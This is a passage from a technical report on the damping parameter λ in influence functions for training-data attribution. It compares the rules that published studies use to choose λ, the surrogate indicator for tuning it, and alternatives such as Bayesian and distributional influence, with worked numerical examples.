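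The correction is especially useful for transformers, where the gradient for a sequence is a sum over its tokens. A sequence of 512 tokens has 512 times the curvature of one token if the tokens' contributions are independent with mean zero, and 512² times if they are identical. This difference could move the curvature in a direction from far below λ to far above it. Grosse and colleagues estimate A and S as if tokens were independent, but compute the corrected eigenvalues from the full summed gradients.

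They also restrict the scores to the feed-forward layers and hold all other parameters fixed. In the penalized problem, this amounts to infinite damping of the attention layers and embeddings.

Bae and colleagues used LiSSA for the errors in the table above, and EK-FAC adds further errors. Wang and colleagues' EK-FAC-accelerated solver reduces these added errors. For a network with convolution layers, scores computed with this solver and averaged over several trained models reached a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. A low LDS for EK-FAC is therefore not by itself evidence that the damped question is the wrong one.

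### Damping the two factors separately

Some implementations damp A and S separately. Sindlinger and colleagues do so to save computation when they compress gradients with random projections. If the inverse splits into one matrix for each side of the weight gradient, they can combine each with a projection in advance and never build the full-size transformed gradient. A single λ added to αᵢσⱼ prevents this split. They therefore add λ times the mean eigenvalue of A to each αᵢ, and λ times the mean eigenvalue of S to each σⱼ. The divisor becomes

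(αᵢ + λᾱ)(σⱼ + λσ̄) = αᵢσⱼ + λᾱσⱼ + λσ̄αᵢ + λ²ᾱσ̄

where ᾱ and σ̄ are the two means. The amount added now depends on the direction. The table compares the divisors at λ = 0.1, in units where both means are 1.

| αᵢ | σⱼ | No damping | Joint damping | Factored damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100.1 | 102.01 |

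Factored damping gives ten times as much weight as joint damping to a direction that is flat in both factors, but about a tenth as much to a direction that is flat in one factor and steep in the other. At the same nominal λ, factored damping is therefore weaker than joint damping in the first case and stronger in the second.

Factored damping still corresponds to a penalized problem, but the penalty includes two terms besides the squared distance. The term λσ̄αᵢ penalizes changes in the layer's outputs, and λᾱσⱼ penalizes changes in the gradients the layer passes back.

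In practice the two schemes gave similar rankings. Sindlinger and colleagues compared them on the model they had trained on 5.6 billion tokens, using 16 pairs of query sentences for each grammatical construction and 500,000 candidate training sentences. The Spearman correlation between the two schemes' scores was 0.90 to 0.97. In a larger test at λ = 0.1, an average of 54.1 percent of the ten sentences K-FAC ranked highest contained the right construction under factored damping, compared with 55.9 percent under joint damping. Lowering λ to 0.01 reduced these figures to 52.7 and 55.0 percent. These percentages measure how often the top-ranked sentences are relevant, so they don't show which scheme better predicts the effect of removing sentences from the training data.

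### The values that language-model studies use

Grosse and colleagues set λ separately for each layer, at 0.1 times the mean of the layer's EK-FAC eigenvalues, so each layer has its own penalty strength in the penalized problem. They give no reason for the factor of 0.1.

This rule keeps λ proportional to the average curvature, but the share of directions it suppresses depends on the shape of the spectrum. In a layer with 4 million weights, if the eigenvalues fall in proportion to 1/rank, roughly as Meterez and colleagues measured, about 2.5 million of them exceed λ. If they fall as 1/rank², only about 4,900 do.

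Later studies often reuse the factor of 0.1. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which examines how language models learn grammar rules from sentences that don't directly show them, combines damping of 0.1 times the mean eigenvalue with EK-FAC and the empirical Fisher. It defends the empirical Fisher partly on the ground that it uses only the ranking of training sentences, not the size of their scores. That defense would not extend to λ, because damping can change the ranking.

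Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used almost no damping for EK-FAC in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts and tested whether attribution methods could find the documents that taught each fact. They set λ to 10⁻¹², which they describe as "effectively none", reasoning that about 130,000 token positions are enough to determine the two factors well. This reasoning treats damping as protection against noise in the curvature estimate. In Bae and colleagues' view, λ also limits how far the model may move, and estimating a tiny eigenvalue precisely does not impose that limit.

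Yu and colleagues used relative damping for methods that compress gradients first. For two of these, LoGra and TrackStar, they added 0.001 times the mean diagonal entry of each layer's curvature matrix, which equals its mean eigenvalue. They explain that these matrices vary in scale by orders of magnitude between layers, so any fixed λ would dominate some matrices and be negligible in others.

| Study | Method | Damping |
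|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | EK-FAC | 0.1 × mean eigenvalue of the layer |
| *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* | EK-FAC with empirical Fisher | 0.1 × mean eigenvalue |
| Sindlinger and colleagues | K-FAC with factored damping | 0.1 × mean eigenvalue of each factor |
| Yu and colleagues | EK-FAC with empirical Fisher | 10⁻¹², the same for every layer |
| Yu and colleagues | LoGra, TrackStar | 0.001 × mean eigenvalue of the layer |
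| Yu and colleagues | TRAK | 10⁻⁶ × mean eigenvalue of a matrix of gradient dot products |

These differences make the methods harder to compare. In one of Yu and colleagues' tasks, EK-FAC found 70 percent of the relevant documents when a single document taught each fact, while LoGra and TrackStar each found less than 35 percent. The methods differed in both compression and damping, so the result does not show how much either one contributed.

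Current software allows all of these choices. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library that runs K-FAC, EK-FAC and TrackStar on models with billions of parameters. The library's documentation, *Influence Functions & Preconditioners*, lists the damping factor among the settings users usually include. Sindlinger and colleagues ran their experiments in this library with a default of λ = 0.1. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), which extends influence scores to groups of examples, uses the damped Gauss-Newton matrix with EK-FAC and treats λ as a hyperparameter to select.

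### Whether anyone asked this question

People who compute influence scores usually want to know what the model would have done without certain data, rather than what it would do under a penalty of 0.1 times the mean eigenvalue. Critics can therefore object that Bae and colleagues defend the score's accuracy by choosing a target to match what the score already estimates.

A question of this kind can be constructed for any positive definite matrix M, because −M⁻¹∇L(z, θˢ) is the exact first-order answer to the problem of minimizing ε L(z, θ) + ½(θ − θˢ)ᵀM(θ − θˢ). If M is the identity, the resulting score is the plain gradient dot product. Giving the exact answer to a modified problem is therefore no reason to prefer one curvature matrix over another unless that problem is worth asking about.

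The G term is easy to defend because it penalizes changes in the model's predictions. The λ term penalizes distance between parameters, which need not correspond to any change in the model's behavior. For example, rescaling a ReLU unit's weights in a way that leaves every prediction unchanged can still change the damped score at the same λ.

The best reply is that the original question is often incomplete too. When many parameter settings fit the data equally well, the effect of deleting an example depends on the initialization, the order of the data and the length of training. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the leave-one-out effect is highly sensitive to randomness in training and can miss effects that appear only when a group of examples is removed. Completing the question requires a rule for how the parameters may change, and λ makes one such rule explicit. Bae and colleagues add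 that common uses, such as finding mislabeled examples, do not require an exact prediction of retraining.

That reply is weaker when someone does care about a particular training run. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and compared scores with 400 retrained models. EK-FAC reached an LDS of 0.26, while MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training process, reached 0.98. The effects of retraining were therefore predictable in that setting, but EK-FAC mostly failed to predict them. Damping may not be the main reason, because EK-FAC also approximates the curvature and uses only the final parameters.

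The link to early stopping offers a way to choose λ to match a question a user might ask. Someone who plans T more steps of gradient descent at learning rate η could set λ near 1/(ηT), and the score would estimate how extra weight on an example changes the result of that training. The 0.1 rule has no such derivation. If two values of λ rank different examples highest, both rankings can be correct for their own problems, and the proximal derivation gives no reason to prefer either.

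## The view that damping should be tuned to predict retraining

Someone who wants to know what a retrained model would do can compute scores at several values of λ, compare them with retrained models and keep the value that predicts best. This treats λ as a statistical setting, like the penalty in ridge regression, which analysts usually choose by how well the fitted model predicts new data.

### Noise and shrinkage

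An unpenalized regression on n examples with noise variance σ² estimates the coefficient along a direction of curvature h with error variance σ²/(nh), so coefficients in flat directions are noisy. A ridge penalty λ multiplies each estimate by h/(h + λ), which reduces the noise but biases the estimate toward zero.

An influence score faces the same trade-off. Let s be the true effect of retraining along one direction, and suppose the undamped score equals s plus an error with mean zero and variance v. The error may come from a misestimated eigenvalue, from compressing the gradients, or from curvature that changes as the parameters move. Damping multiplies the term by w = h/(h + λ), and the expected squared error becomes

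(1 − w)²s² + w²v

The first part is the signal lost to shrinkage, and the second is the remaining noise. Their sum is smallest when w = s²/(s² + v), which means λ = hv/s².

In ridge regression v is σ²/(nh), so the h cancels, and one λ is right for every direction if the true coefficients are about equally large in all of them. This need not hold for influence scores. Suppose the error is typically twice the true effect in a direction with curvature 0.01, and half the true effect in a direction with curvature 1. The best λ is 0.04 for the first direction and 0.25 for the second. A single tuned value is a compromise between them, and how well it works depends on how errors vary with curvature in that network.

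### Evidence from training penalties

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that influence scores agreed better with retraining as the training penalty λ, which this report calls δ, increased. They also proved error bounds that shrink as λ grows. Wang and colleagues, in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, list this often-cited result among earlier findings on the choice of λ. It can look like support for large damping values, but the λ in the 2019 study is part of the training objective. The score uses the exact Hessian of that objective, and Koh and colleagues kept the same penalty when they removed examples and retrained. They added no damping after training because their models were logistic regressions, whose penalized loss is convex, so none was needed.

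In their main experiment, they tested whether summed influence scores can predict the effect of removing a group of training examples. They used five datasets, including hospital readmissions, spam and handwritten digits, and chose δ by cross-validation on classification performance. For each dataset they built up to 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25 to 25 percent of the training examples. They deliberately made many of the groups from similar examples, such as ones with similar features or gradients, so that removing them would change the model a lot. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 to 0.99, although the predictions were usually too small.

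The theory only partly explains this. The error of a Newton step, which recomputes the curvature after removing the group, is at most proportional to 1/(σ_min + δ)³, where σ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the unpenalized Hessian. When the group consists of copies of one example, the Newton step's estimate of the effect is between 1 and 1 + σ_max/δ times the influence estimate, where σ_max is the largest eigenvalue. In the experiments, δ was much smaller than σ_max, so this bound allows very large errors, but the actual agreement was far better. No such bound exists for mixed groups. On synthetic data, Koh and colleagues constructed groups for which the influence estimate and the Newton step had opposite signs.

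To test the role of δ, they trained new models at a range of penalties on four datasets and retrained for every group at every penalty. The correlation generally rose with δ. This is because removing examples changes the parameters and the curvature less under a stronger penalty, which makes a linear estimate more accurate. Damping does not change the model, so it cannot help in this way.

The table returns to the one-parameter example from the beginning of this report. It shows the estimate for deleting the point (2, 3) when a constant of 2 enters the average training objective as a penalty, and when the same constant is added only to the matrix being inverted.

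| | Predicted change | Actual change | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, no damping | +1.67 | +5 | 3 |
| Training penalty δ = 2 | −0.83 | −1.25 | 1.5 |
| Damping λ = 2 | +0.83 | +5 | 6 |

The penalty halves the discrepancy, while the damping doubles it. The signs change in the second row because the penalized model underpredicts the deleted point instead of overpredicting it. The 2019 results are therefore good evidence that regularized convex models have accurate influence scores, but they do not support heavy damping. Koh and colleagues also left open whether their findings hold for neural networks.

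### When more damping improves the LDS

Wang and colleagues study damping proper: their λ enters only after training. They work with the score

−∇f(θ*)ᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θ*)

where F is the empirical Fisher, the average outer product of the training gradients. The query output f is the log-odds that the model assigns to the correct class. Their aim is to find the λ with the highest linear datamodeling score (LDS) without retraining anything.

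LDS is hard to analyze because it uses ranks and depends on which subsets are sampled. Wang and colleagues replace the rank correlation with the Pearson correlation and take it over all subsets of a given size. This gives a smooth function of λ, so they can determine whether it is rising or falling.

Let hⱼ now be the eigenvalues of F and aⱼ the components of ∇f along its eigenvectors. The prediction for a subset depends on the subset's average gradient. At a minimum the training gradients sum to zero, and the covariance matrix of this average over random subsets is then F times a constant. Up to a constant, the variance of the predictions is therefore t₂, where

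tₖ = Σⱼ hⱼaⱼ² / (hⱼ + λ)ᵏ

Let r be the covariance between the predictions and the retrained outputs, again up to a constant. The correlation is proportional to r/√t₂. Raising λ shrinks the predictions, which lowers √t₂ and usually r. The correlation rises if √t₂ falls by a larger proportion than r does.

Computing r requires retrained models. Wang and colleagues get part of the way without them by proving that the correlation is rising at λ whenever

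r/√(o·t₁) > t₂/√(t₁t₃)

The quantity o on the left also depends on retraining. The left side is a weighted cosine similarity between two lists, each with one entry per training example. One list holds the negated gradient dot products with the query, and the other holds the average effect of including each example when retraining. The right side uses only the trained model. Both sides lie between 0 and 1 if r is positive.

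The condition is sufficient but not necessary for the correlation to rise with λ, because the proof replaces one term that depends on retraining with an upper bound. If the condition holds for every λ up to some value, that value gives a higher correlation than any smaller one.

From this they derive their main theoretical result: for most queries, the correlation rises with λ over some range starting at zero. Some damping is then better than none, even though the empirical Fisher has no negative eigenvalues to repair. The proof needs several assumptions besides training having reached a minimum:

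- The query resembles the training data, in that its squared gradient component along each eigenvector is within constant factors of the training average.
- The covariance between the subset gradient and the retrained output shrinks quickly in flat directions. Its square must be at most a constant times h^(1+ε), for some ε above zero.
- One fixed vector exists whose dot products with the training gradients reproduce the average effects of including each example.
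- The undamped predictions correlate positively with retraining, and the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is small enough.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these do not always strictly hold. They show that the undamped correlation is positive when the query is a training example, because including an example in training normally raises the model's output on it. They have no proof for new queries.

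The assumption about flat directions deserves the most scrutiny. In effect, the theorem assumes that these directions matter less in actual retraining than the undamped score implies, and concludes that one should damp them. If the undamped score predicted retraining perfectly, the squared covariance would be proportional to h, not to a higher power of h, and the correlation would already be 1 at λ = 0, so damping could not raise it. For a finite matrix, a large enough constant always makes the assumption true, but it also makes the requirement on the smallest eigenvalue harder to meet.

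It is unsettled whether low-curvature directions matter less. Hu and colleagues point out that discarding them is safe when the goal is to approximate a damped score, while the cutoff experiments by Wang, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the same directions help predict retraining. They list this as an open question.

### A rule that needs no retraining

The right side of the condition is the basis of a practical rule. Wang and colleagues call it the surrogate indicator:

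ξ = t₂/√(t₁t₃)

To choose λ, one proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a list of candidate values and a set of test queries.
2. At each candidate, compute ξ for every query and take the average.
3. Use the candidate whose average is closest to 0.5.

The indicator ξ measures how evenly the score weights its directions. Direction j has weight 1/(hⱼ + λ), and ξ equals 1 only if all the weights are equal, as they are in the limit of large λ. In general, ξ² = 1/(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, with each direction counted in proportion to hⱼaⱼ²/(hⱼ + λ). For a single query, setting ξ to 0.5 therefore means choosing a λ at which the standard deviation of the weights is about 1.7 times their mean.

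Take the matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01 and the query with components (1, 0.1), as in the earlier example of two training examples that trade places. Then

tₖ = 1/(1 + λ)ᵏ + 0.0001/(0.01 + λ)ᵏ

At λ = 0 this gives t₁ = 1.01, t₂ = 2 and t₃ = 101, so ξ = 2/10.1, or about 0.20. At λ = 0.02 the three sums are 0.984, 1.072 and 4.646, and ξ is 0.50. The rule therefore picks a λ of about twice the smaller eigenvalue. Training example B still ranks above A at that value, because their order reverses only at λ = 0.056.

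Whether 0.02 is a good choice depends on something ξ cannot measure. Suppose first that retraining moves the output along both directions exactly as the undamped score predicts. Then suppose instead that retraining never moves it along the flat direction, perhaps because training is too short. The trained model, the matrix and ξ are identical in the two cases, but the correlations between predicted and retrained outputs are not:

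| λ | ξ | Correlation if the flat direction matters as predicted | Correlation if it does not matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The best λ is zero in the first case and as large as possible in the second. The rule's λ is not optimal in either case, but it loses at most about a tenth of the attainable correlation in each, whereas each extreme loses more than a quarter in one of them. This suggests that a rule that ignores retraining could still work in practice because it avoids a large loss in either case.

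### How well the rule works

Wang and colleagues tested the rule in six settings, with both the empirical-Fisher score and TRAK, whose curvature matrix is closer to a Gauss-Newton matrix:

| Data | Model | Numbers kept per gradient |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 512 |
| MNIST | Logistic regression | all |
| MNIST | Small fully connected network | 512 |
| MNIST | Small fully connected network | 4,096 |
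| CIFAR-2 (two classes of CIFAR-10) | ResNet-9 | 4,096 |
| MAESTRO (piano music) | Music Transformer | 4,096 |

The chosen λ generally gave a much higher LDS than λ = 0, and in many settings that LDS was close to the highest on the curve. The method also succeeded with TRAK, which is encouraging because the theory covers only the empirical Fisher.

For comparison, they also set λ to a fixed percentile of the eigenvalues of F (the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th or 90th), which is a natural choice if damping is meant to repair a nearly singular matrix. No single percentile worked well throughout. A percentile counts all directions equally, including those that barely affect the query, while ξ takes account of the query's gradient.

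The LDS curve kept a similar shape when the random subsets contained 25, 50 or 75 percent of the training data, so the choice of λ does not seem to depend much on subset size.

Wang and colleagues did not derive the threshold of 0.5 but chose it because it worked in all their settings. In principle, the threshold should be the left side of the condition, which varies with the query and with λ and requires retraining to compute. They report that 0.4 and 0.6 work about as well, because the averaged ξ rises steeply around 0.5 as λ increases, so different thresholds select similar values of λ. In the two-direction example, thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 select λ = 0.014 and λ = 0.026. The exact threshold is therefore unimportant in these settings, but this does not show that the correct threshold is near 0.5 elsewhere. The largest model tested was a music transformer, and none of the six settings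 involved a language model or the EK-FAC approximation that most language-model studies use.

The rule can also give odd results for individual queries. With the same two eigenvalues, a query with components (1, 0.01) has ξ = 0.71 at λ = 0, and ξ rises with λ, so the rule picks the smallest candidate. For a query with components (1, 1), ξ also starts at 0.71, but it falls to 0.51 near λ = 0.045 before rising toward 1. Averaging over many queries evidently smooths this out, since the averaged indicator increased steadily with λ in every setting that Wang and colleagues plotted. Without averaging, the rule can still give three different values for three queries to one model.

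### The cost of tuning against real retraining

Without such a rule, tuning λ requires the retraining that influence functions were meant to avoid. Mlodozeniec and colleagues raise this objection in their work on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They say tuning λ would be infeasible in most applications, so they report results for default values as well as for the best ones.

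They consider this a significant limitation of TRAK and of D-TRAK, a variant with a modified loss. Both often failed completely when λ was too small and did noticeably worse when it was not tuned to the problem. For influence functions with EK-FAC, any sufficiently small λ generally worked reasonably well. If that held more widely, the best way to address the tuning problem would be to improve the curvature approximation rather than the rule for selecting λ. The EK-FAC result is compatible with the theorem of Wang and colleagues, which gives the direction in which LDS changes near λ = 0 but not the size of the gain.

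The objection is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because changing the damping does not change the trained models. One set of retrained models is enough to compare any number of λ values, whereas Koh and colleagues had to retrain for each penalty. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, for example, tests sensitivity to λ at five values from 0.005 to 0.1 on a small two-layer network, keeping the retraining protocol unchanged. For a large language model, even the first set of retrained models takes too much compute, and a λ tuned on a smaller model may not transfer, since the best settings differ between datasets and architectures.

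In the most recent proposal, Hu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the surrogate indicator, accept the computation needed to tune λ. They recommend a two-stage procedure for scores that use compressed gradients. In the first stage, the user compresses the gradients only lightly, tries a range of λ on a small validation set and keeps the value that gives the best result on the task at hand. In the second, the user holds λ fixed and increases the size of the compressed gradients until it is large enough relative to the effective dimension.

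Choosing λ first prevents compression error, which by itself favors heavy damping, from determining the value of λ. But when the task is predicting retraining, choosing λ requires retrained models, so the procedure doesn't reduce the compute needed for tuning.

### Best for what?

Tuning also requires a target, and LDS is only one candidate. Wang and colleagues list their reliance on it as a limitation. LDS is unaffected by errors that shift or rescale all the predictions for a query together. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found an error it could miss. Their influence functions predicted that removing data would lower the loss on a generated image about as often as raise it, but in practice removal mostly raised it. A λ chosen for its LDS could leave such an error in place. Anyone who needs the size of an effect, for example to decide how much one source of data contributed, would have to tune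 against a different measure.

The wrong calculation can get a higher LDS than the right one. In the same experiments, when the query output was a standard bound on the image's log-probability, scores computed from the gradient of the training loss predicted the bound better than scores computed from the gradient of the bound itself. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also note that the designers of D-TRAK chose its modifications for their effect on LDS, without a theoretical reason. Tuning λ changes the method much less, but it can also compensate for an unrelated defect, in which case the chosen value is weak evidence about the model's curvature.

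Finding relevant training text is another purpose, and it may call for another λ. Sindlinger and colleagues measured how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the same grammatical construction as the query. With EK-FAC, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 changed the percentages as follows:

| Construction | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns ("the boy hurt himself") | 35.3 | 37.3 |
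| "There are" with a quantifier | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| Questions with "which" | 48.5 | 48.1 |
| Words such as "any" that need a negation | 48.8 | 48.8 |

The better value of λ depends on the construction and, for the last two, also on the choice between EK-FAC and K-FAC. The differences here are at most two percentage points, so precise tuning would gain little for this purpose. Two values are too few to locate the optimum, and without an LDS for the same model, the comparison can't show whether the two purposes need different values.

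The best λ may also differ between layers. Tuning each layer separately would mean searching over dozens of settings at once, with a benchmark too noisy to distinguish most of the combinations. Setting λ to a common multiple of each layer's mean eigenvalue leaves only the multiple to tune, which makes the search feasible but assumes that the best multiple is the same in every layer.

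## The view that the inverse Hessian should be replaced

Some researchers reject the assumption behind tuning λ, which is that a damped inverse is roughly the right object. They argue that the classical score is undefined when the Hessian is singular or indefinite, and that adding a constant to the diagonal produces a number without giving it a meaning. They instead define influence as a covariance between losses, as a derivative taken through the training run, or with an inverse that leaves out the flat directions. The main objection is that each of these definitions has its own scale setting, which may play the same role as λ.

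### What a singular Hessian rules out

The argument is right about a singular Hessian but goes too far for an indefinite one, as Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues showed in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023). Suppose training stopped at θˢ, where no eigenvalue of H is zero. For every small ε there is then exactly one nearby point θ(ε) at which the reweighted loss has the same gradient that J had at θˢ:

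∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = ∇J(θˢ)

Differentiating at ε = 0 gives the classical formula, θ′(0) = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θˢ). The proof doesn't require convexity or a finished training run. If θˢ is a strict local minimum, so is θ(ε). The score is therefore meaningful even when H is indefinite, although retraining need not end at θ(ε), as the earlier example with negative curvature showed. Adding a small λ does not remove large negative eigenvalues. In the ResNet that Schioppa and colleagues examined, the smallest eigenvalue was about −5 and the regularization constant was on the order of 0.0001, so making the Hessian positive definite would take a constant about 50,000 times larger.

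### Influence as a covariance

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* avoids the inverse by replacing the single trained model with a probability distribution over parameters. Let the density of θ be proportional to exp(−Σᵢ wᵢL(zᵢ, θ)) times a prior, where wᵢ is the weight of example i. Parameters that fit the data well are then the most probable. The quantity of interest is the average query output under this distribution, E[f]. Differentiating with respect to the weight of one example z, at weight 1, gives

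dE[f]/dw = −(E[f L] − E[f]E[L]) = −Cov(f, L)

Giving a training example z more weight makes parameters with a high loss on z less probable. If the query output tends to be high at those parameters, the average query output falls. The covariance between the loss on z and the query output exists whether or not the Hessian has an inverse.

Sampling from the full distribution is infeasible for a deep network, and users usually care about the model they have. The paper therefore uses a localized distribution with density proportional to

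exp(−nβ J(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²)

Here γ is the localization strength, and the inverse temperature β sets how strongly the data count, so that nβ acts as an effective number of examples. The sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise:

1. Start a chain at θˢ.
2. Estimate the gradient of J on a random batch, multiply it by nβ, and add γ(θ − θˢ), which pulls the parameters back.
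3. Move against this sum by half the step size, then add Gaussian noise whose variance equals the step size.
4. Run the training examples and queries through the model and record their losses.
5. Repeat over many steps and several chains, then compute the covariance between each training loss and each query loss.

If the loss is bounded below, the localized distribution exists for every positive γ, so negative curvature causes no pole here. The samples drift toward lower loss along directions of negative curvature.

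### The damped score inside the covariance

Suppose θˢ is a local minimum and write d = θ − θˢ. Close to θˢ the exponent is, up to a constant, −½dᵀ(nβH + γI)d, so the distribution is approximately Gaussian with covariance matrix (nβH + γI)⁻¹. To first order f changes by ∇fᵀd and L by ∇Lᵀd. The covariance of these two linear terms gives

−Cov(f, L) ≈ −∇fᵀ(nβH + γI)⁻¹∇L = −(1/nβ) ∇fᵀ(H + (γ/nβ) I)⁻¹∇L

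This is the damped influence score, up to a factor that is the same for every example, with λ = γ/(nβ). The paper presents the derivation for β = 1. Keeping β makes it possible to convert the settings of its experiments into the damping that they imply:

| Experiment | nβ | γ | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v1 on ImageNet | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Pythia-2.8B, influence between tokens | 2,000 | 7,000 | 3.5 |
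| Pythia models, speed comparison | 30 | 300 | 10 |
| ResNet-9, comparison with retraining | 200 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Pythia-14M, comparison with retraining | 800 | 50,000 | 62.5 |

These values are very large for an averaged Hessian. In the ResNet-9 comparison, the paper used a damping of 10⁻⁸ for EK-FAC. If the EK-FAC code also averages the curvature, the two methods' damping values differ by a factor of about five billion.

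The covariance also contains terms that no damped score has. The next one is −½ tr(∇²f Σ ∇²L Σ), where Σ is the Gaussian's covariance matrix and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. It can be nonzero even if both gradients are zero. For example, if a model has one parameter θ, the training loss and query loss are both ½θ², and the Gaussian is centered at θ = 0 with variance 0.1, then every damped score is zero but the Bayesian influence is −0.005. Extra weight on the training example narrows the distribution without moving the best parameter, and this lowers the average query loss. Whether that counts as influence depends on whether one cares about a single model or a distribution of models around it.

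The derivation shows that, where the classical theory works, the replacement reduces to the damped score rather than the undamped one. It doesn't show what the method computes in a real network, because it relies on the Gaussian approximation, which the paper itself calls invalid for neural networks.

### Tests against EK-FAC

The main test used a ResNet-9 with about 2 million parameters and 47,500 CIFAR-10 images. The experimenters retrained the network on 100 random subsets, recorded the loss on 10,000 test images, and repeated the procedure with five seeds. Bayesian influence matched EK-FAC within the margin of error, though it did slightly better when the pool of training images was small and slightly worse when it was large. Both methods beat TRAK and the plain gradient dot product. EK-FAC was about five times faster than Bayesian influence.

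Three features of the test limit what one can conclude from the tie. Scores varied more between seeds than between methods. The retrained networks were trained for one epoch, while the network used to compute the scores was trained for eight. The paper's LDS formula also correlates predicted and actual losses across queries within each retrained model, instead of across models for each query as is usual. Under this formula, a method can do well by predicting which test images are generally hard, even if it can't identify which subset of the data made them harder.

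Bayesian influence did worse on a language model. For Pythia-14M fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, its best LDS from a wide search over settings was 0.110, compared with 0.198 for the gradient dot product and 0.221 for EK-FAC. The paper attributes the gap to immature sampling practice, and sampling noise is a plausible cause. The experiment used 1,200 draws, which would estimate a correlation only to within about 0.03 even if they were independent, and successive draws from a chain are not. The sampler also varied only the attention weights, so it ignored any influence that acts through the other layers.

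Speed is the better argument for sampling at scale. For the largest Pythia models in the comparison, with 400 training sequences and 18 queries, sampling was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC, which must first estimate and decompose its curvature factors. Sampling also gives the influence of every training token on every query token at once. But retraining models to check accuracy would have taken too much compute at that size, so the comparison covers only speed.

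### Influence through the training run

Another replacement differentiates the training procedure itself. Let r be the derivative of the current parameters with respect to ε, the extra weight on z. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes it by

r ← r − η(H r + ∇L(z, θ))

where H and ∇L are those at the current parameters. The term H r carries forward the effect of earlier steps. TracIn, a popular method that adds up gradient dot products from saved checkpoints, leaves this term out, as Schioppa and colleagues point out. If r settles down, the bracket must be zero, so H r = −∇L(z, θ), which is the classical equation again.

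*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) turned this observation into a theorem. The paper treats a training run as one draw from a distribution over models, because initialization and batch order are random, and defines influence as the change in that distribution when an example is removed. The change need not be a shift in the mean. In a small regression problem, removing the example with the most influence on the distribution shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions far more variable from run to run. Removing a different example shifted the average most. The paper also attributes the failures of leave-one-out tests mainly to training noise.

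Their theorem says that, under certain conditions, r converges to

−H⁺∇L(z, θ*) + a component along directions where H is zero

where H⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of H. Nothing in the proof requires the loss to be convex or to have a single minimum.

Flat directions are still a problem, because the leftover component may never converge and generally depends on the order of the training data. It is zero in the earlier example with θ = α + β, because the model is linear and no training gradient points along the flat direction. For a neural network on a small regression dataset, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the query gradient had only a tiny component along flat directions, so the leftover hardly affected predictions. Late in training, the pseudo-inverse scores reached a correlation of about 90 percent with the exact derivative.

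The exclusion of directions of negative curvature is a more serious gap. The account does not assume convexity, but its theorem covers only runs that converge to a local minimum, where H has no negative eigenvalues. Many trained networks violate this assumption. At a saddle, r diverges, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest that one could regard this as a limitation of the usual notion of influence.

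Other conditions matter too:

- The gradients must change smoothly, which excludes networks of plain ReLU units.
- The learning rates must shrink, yet have an infinite sum.
- At every minimum, the gradient of z must have no component along flat directions. Otherwise r would grow forever.
- The nonzero eigenvalues must all exceed some fixed positive number.

The last condition doesn't specify a scale. A finite matrix always has a smallest nonzero eigenvalue, but the response along a direction with curvature h approaches its limit only as fast as exp(−hS) shrinks, where S is the sum of the learning rates. For S = 10,000, the response along a direction with curvature 0.001 has effectively converged, while with curvature 0.00001 it has covered less than 10 percent of the distance to its limit. Measured spectra have many eigenvalues between these two values.

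Another theorem in the same paper does not model a training run. It assumes that trained models follow a Boltzmann distribution, with density proportional to exp(−βJ(θ)), and lets β go to infinity, so that all the probability concentrates on the global minima. Among small, smooth shifts of the parameters, the pseudo-inverse formula then gives the best match to the distribution for the reweighted loss, up to second order in ε. The proof assumes that z has the same loss at every global minimum. This holds if every global minimum fits every training target exactly, but then under squared loss the gradient of z's loss is zero, and so is its influence. Where the flat directions run along the set of minima, adding a shift along them does not change the match to this order. The theorem therefore supports using the inverse along curved directions, but it does not justify setting the flat component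 to zero.

### How long a prediction lasts

The 2023 paper by Schioppa and colleagues reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from the same recursion. They bound the distance between the parameters with and without the reweighting by

C ε S (1 + exp(2AS))

where C limits how much the reweighting can change a gradient and A limits how fast the loss and its gradient can vary. At A = 5, raising S from 0.1 to 1 multiplies the bound by about 59,000. An influence score assumes that the change in parameters is proportional to ε, which fails once the two runs have moved far apart.

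This is only an upper limit, and they call it pessimistic. But in their experiments the derivative did grow faster than linearly with the number of steps. The scores also became less accurate over training time in BERT, a 2018 language model, and in ResNet models, even with all randomness held fixed. They conclude that influence functions predict the result of a limited number of fine-tuning steps, not of retraining in general. They applied this by correcting individual mispredictions with a few gradient steps on influential examples.

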